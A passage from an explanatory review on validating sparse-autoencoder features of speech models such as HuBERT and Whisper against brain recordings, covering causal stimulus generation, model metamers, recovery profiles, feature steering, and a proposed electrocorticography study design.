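In a recording of natural speech, a feature's activity varies with many other things, but new stimuli can separate them. Antonello, Singh and colleagues (2024) developed a method to do this with text in *Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories*. They began with encoding models fitted to 20 hours of fMRI recordings from each of three people listening to stories. For each voxel, they found the short phrases with the highest predicted responses and had a language model summarise them in a few words, such as "food preparation". A language model then wrote stories in which each paragraph focused on one voxel's summary, and the same three people read them in the scanner.

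Of 51 voxels, 41 responded more to their own paragraph than to the others. About half would have done so by chance, so the summaries clearly captured something about what the voxels respond to, though many voxels also responded to paragraphs on related subjects. The average increase was 0.198 standard deviations, while most voxels could have reached an estimated 0.4 to 0.7.

A further experiment comes closer to the test that dictionary features need. Three brain areas respond to places, and paragraphs written to activate any one of them also activated the other two. Place names and directions usually occur together in ordinary text, so the researchers had the language model write stories that contained only one of the two. Place names then activated the retrosplenial cortex more than the other two areas. Surprisingly, descriptions of unappetising food did the same for the parahippocampal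 place area. The attempt to distinguish the third area failed, because stories about directions activated all three.

In *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024) fitted a GPT-based encoding model to fMRI responses to 1,000 sentences, then used it to choose other sentences to test. According to EL Gazette, an English-teaching magazine, they searched 1.8 million sentences and selected 250 with a high predicted response and 250 with a low one. In people whose data were not used to fit the model, the first set strongly increased activity in the language network and the second suppressed it. Of eleven sentence properties, they found that surprisal and well-formedness mattered most to the response.

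This is impressive control over a brain response, and it shows that the model did not merely memorise its training sentences. But it cannot validate feature directions. Rotating the activation vectors leaves a ridge model's predictions unchanged, so the rotated model would select the same 500 sentences. To compare two dictionaries, a researcher has to choose stimuli for which the two predict different responses.

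For speech, the words "peak", "speak" and "beak" offer such a contrast. The /p/ in "peak" ends in a puff of air, but the one in "speak" does not, so it sounds much like the /b/ in "beak". English speakers still count it as a /p/. An acoustic feature should group "speak" with "beak", and a phoneme feature should group it with "peak". Martin, Gauthier and colleagues (2023), in *Probing self-supervised speech models for phonetic and phonemic information*, trained classifiers to make both groupings from HuBERT's activation vectors, using recordings of single words by one speaker. They included other sounds that follow an /s/, so a classifier could not succeed just by detecting the /s/ before the /p/.

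HuBERT made both distinctions almost perfectly, even in its convolution layers. A HuBERT trained on non-speech sounds did too, and one with random weights did better than chance. Training on speech showed a clear advantage only when the researchers reduced each vector to its main principal components (16 for the speech network). HuBERT therefore contains both kinds of information, and an SAE could yield features for either. An electrode could help show which kind a given feature resembles. If the electrode responds similarly to "speak" and "beak", it matches the acoustic feature, and a list of phonemes would predict the wrong result. Martin and colleagues warn that their speaker's pronunciation may not follow the expected pattern, so such an experiment needs several speakers and acoustic measurements of every word.

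### Sounds that a network cannot tell apart

Another test uses model metamers, which are artificial stimuli that produce nearly the same activation vectors at some layer as a natural stimulus but can otherwise differ from it. A researcher makes one by starting from noise and adjusting it step by step until the vectors match. If the layer ignores the same differences between sounds as a person does, the metamer should sound like the original.

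Feather and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, tested leading vision and hearing networks with metamers, which are synthetic images or sounds that produce nearly the same response in a network as a natural one. Metamers made from the networks' late layers were often completely unrecognisable to people. Other networks tended to fail on the same metamers as people did, which suggests that some of the differences each network ignores are specific to that network. How recognisable a network's metamers were was also separate from how well it did on standard brain comparisons.

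The same method could test a dictionary. A researcher would make a sound that matches the original in its dictionary features but not in the rest of the activation vector, and record the brain's response to both. If the dictionary contains everything in the layer that affects the recorded response, the two responses should be the same. If they differ, the SAE has lost something that affects the response. The researcher would first have to test metamers of the whole layer, because if those already change the response, the problem is in HuBERT rather than the SAE. Like the readout from a whole dictionary, this test assesses the information in the features together and cannot show that each one is a unit.

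### Which parts of the response a model recovers

Two models can predict a brain area equally well and still predict different parts of its response. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score, the target-space recovery profile, that shows these differences. It requires recordings in which people saw each image several times. The researchers split the repetitions in two and predict one half of the responses from the other to find the patterns across voxels that reliably recur. They then fit a model to the same brain area and check how much of each pattern its predictions can produce.

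If Q is a matrix whose columns are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the model's predicted patterns, and u is a recurring pattern of length 1, then

coverage = ‖Qᵀu‖²

Suppose an area has two voxels and the model's predictions vary only in the first, so Q has the single column (1, 0). If the recurring pattern is u = (0.8, 0.6), the coverage is 0.8² = 0.64, because the model captures only the first voxel's part of the pattern.

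Nakamura and colleagues applied this to eight people who had viewed the same 515 photographs. Predictions from another person's brain covered 96% of the most reliable pattern and a weighted average of 87% of the ten most reliable patterns. The researchers then looked at 29 cases in which a trained image network and an untrained copy predicted an area almost equally well. In 23 of them, the difference between the two networks' profiles was larger than 90% of the differences between equally accurate human brains. The trained network covered more in 21 of those 23 cases.

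This method could help distinguish trained speech networks from untrained copies that also score highly. A dictionary from a trained HuBERT and one from an untrained HuBERT might predict the superior temporal gyrus about equally well, yet recover different patterns across its electrodes. So far the evidence comes only from the early and middle stages of the visual cortex. The method also needs repetitions, so a podcast played once would not be enough. The profile tests shared information better than overall accuracy does but, like a ridge score, it cannot identify units.

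### Changing the network

Researchers test whether later layers use a feature by changing its activity while the network runs. Ablation removes the feature, and steering raises or lowers its activity to push the output in a chosen direction.

*Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) compared SAE steering with a simpler method, again to reduce how often Whisper transcribes speech where there is none. The simpler method takes the average activation vector for sounds that don't cause the error, subtracts the average for sounds that do, and adds a multiple of the difference to the activations at one or more layers.

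| Whisper small | Non-speech clips mistaken for speech | Word errors, clear English | Character errors, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 72.6% | 3.5% | 22% |
| Difference vector, best single layer | 62.8% | 3.8% | 25% |
| Difference vectors, three layers | 40.6% | 5.0% | 62% |
| 25 SAE features, last layer | 14.1% | 4.5% | 79% |

The SAE features clearly did better on the errors they were meant to fix, even when the difference vectors did similar damage to English. In their earlier study, Aparin and colleagues had found a smaller advantage, with a simple vector leaving an error rate of about 22%, roughly twice the rate with SAE features. However, the damage to Chinese was severe. Part of it came from inserting the SAE, which raised the Chinese error rate to about 30% before any steering. Aparin and colleagues think this is probably because the SAE wasn't trained on Chinese speech.

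The comparison needs a control dictionary, as work by Korznikov and colleagues shows. They used SAE features to edit single facts in Gemma, for example making it place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language spoken there. A normal SAE scored about 0.72 to 0.74, and a partly random dictionary did as well or better. Fully frozen random directions still had some success, scoring 0.57 to 0.62. With thousands of directions to choose from, some combination will usually have the desired effect. Twenty-five features from a partly random dictionary might therefore steer Whisper nearly as well.

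Results for text models are mixed too. Aparin and colleagues cite one study in which SAE features were no better than ordinary linear classifiers, and others in which the features helped select training data or detect AI-written text.

Even a clear effect from removing or steering a feature doesn't show that the network uses that feature as a unit. In the absorption example, removing the merged feature would ruin the network's handling of /s/ even if later layers read the fricative direction p and the /s/ direction c separately. A more precise experiment would remove only c. If the network has p as a unit, it should then still treat the sound as a fricative but no longer as an /s/. Removal and steering can thus distinguish between dictionaries when a researcher chooses changes that should have different effects under each, just as well-chosen new sounds can in tests against the brain.

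### A design for a speech network

A study of HuBERT could combine these tests. The numbers below are illustrative, but a hospital that already records brain activity in epilepsy patients could run a similar study.

**Dictionaries.** The researchers train SAEs at layers 2, 6 and 10, which are far enough apart that brain recordings might distinguish them. At each layer they use two dictionary sizes and five random starts, for a total of 30 SAEs, and keep only features that recur across starts and sizes. They cut the training audio the same way as in the brain comparison, so that no vector reflects later sound. The controls are frozen random directions, principal components, single artificial neurons, and SAEs trained on HuBERT models that either have random weights or were trained on other sounds.

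In the first recording, patients with dense ECoG grids listen to half an hour of stories. The researchers check that whole layers show some order in each patient. They then pair each electrode with the feature that best predicts its signal, after allowing for a spectrogram and a list of phonemes, and do the same for every control.

Before the second recording, the researchers publish their predictions. For each of 40 electrodes, they choose two sets of short words or syllables. The SAE feature is more active on the first set and the best control feature is more active on the second, although both features predicted the electrode's responses to the stories about equally well. The two sets are equally loud, and both include several speakers. The researchers also predict differences between brain regions, as Guo and colleagues did. Phoneme features from layer 10 should improve predictions more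 in the superior temporal gyrus than in Heschl's gyrus, while acoustic features from layer 2 should show no such difference. Testing this requires patients with electrodes in both regions.

**Second recording.** If responses to two sets differ by 0.3 standard deviations of a single response, 200 presentations of each set give a standard error of √(2/200) = 0.1, a third of the difference. At 1.2 seconds per presentation, one set takes four minutes and sixteen take just over an hour, spread over several sessions. The same sets can be used for many electrodes. The repetitions also make recovery profiles possible.

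The researchers remove each chosen feature from HuBERT's activations while the model predicts masked stretches of speech, and measure how much the model's errors increase on the sounds named in the feature's label. They compare this with the effect of removing equally active control features that change the activation vector by the same amount.

Suppose that 70% of the predictions for the 40 electrodes should succeed if the brain shares the SAE's features, allowing for noise, and 50% if it favours neither dictionary. With 28 correct predictions, the likelihood ratio is

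(0.7/0.5)²⁸ × (0.3/0.5)¹² ≈ 27

With 24 correct, the ratio is about 0.9, so the experiment would be inconclusive. With 20 correct, it is about 1/33, which is strong evidence against a shared set of features. Neighbouring electrodes give similar responses, so the real ratios would be closer to 1, and the researchers should count clusters of electrodes rather than individual ones.

The removal experiment determines how to interpret the prediction results. If removing the features harms HuBERT much more than removing the controls, but only 20 predictions succeed, HuBERT probably uses features that this part of the cortex lacks. If 28 succeed, but removing the features does no more harm than removing the controls, the features may reflect structure in speech that HuBERT passes on without using. It would count against the features themselves if the controls predicted the new responses just as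 well and removing the controls did just as much damage. The SAE would then have found one of many possible ways to divide HuBERT's activity, however well the whole dictionary predicted responses to the stories.
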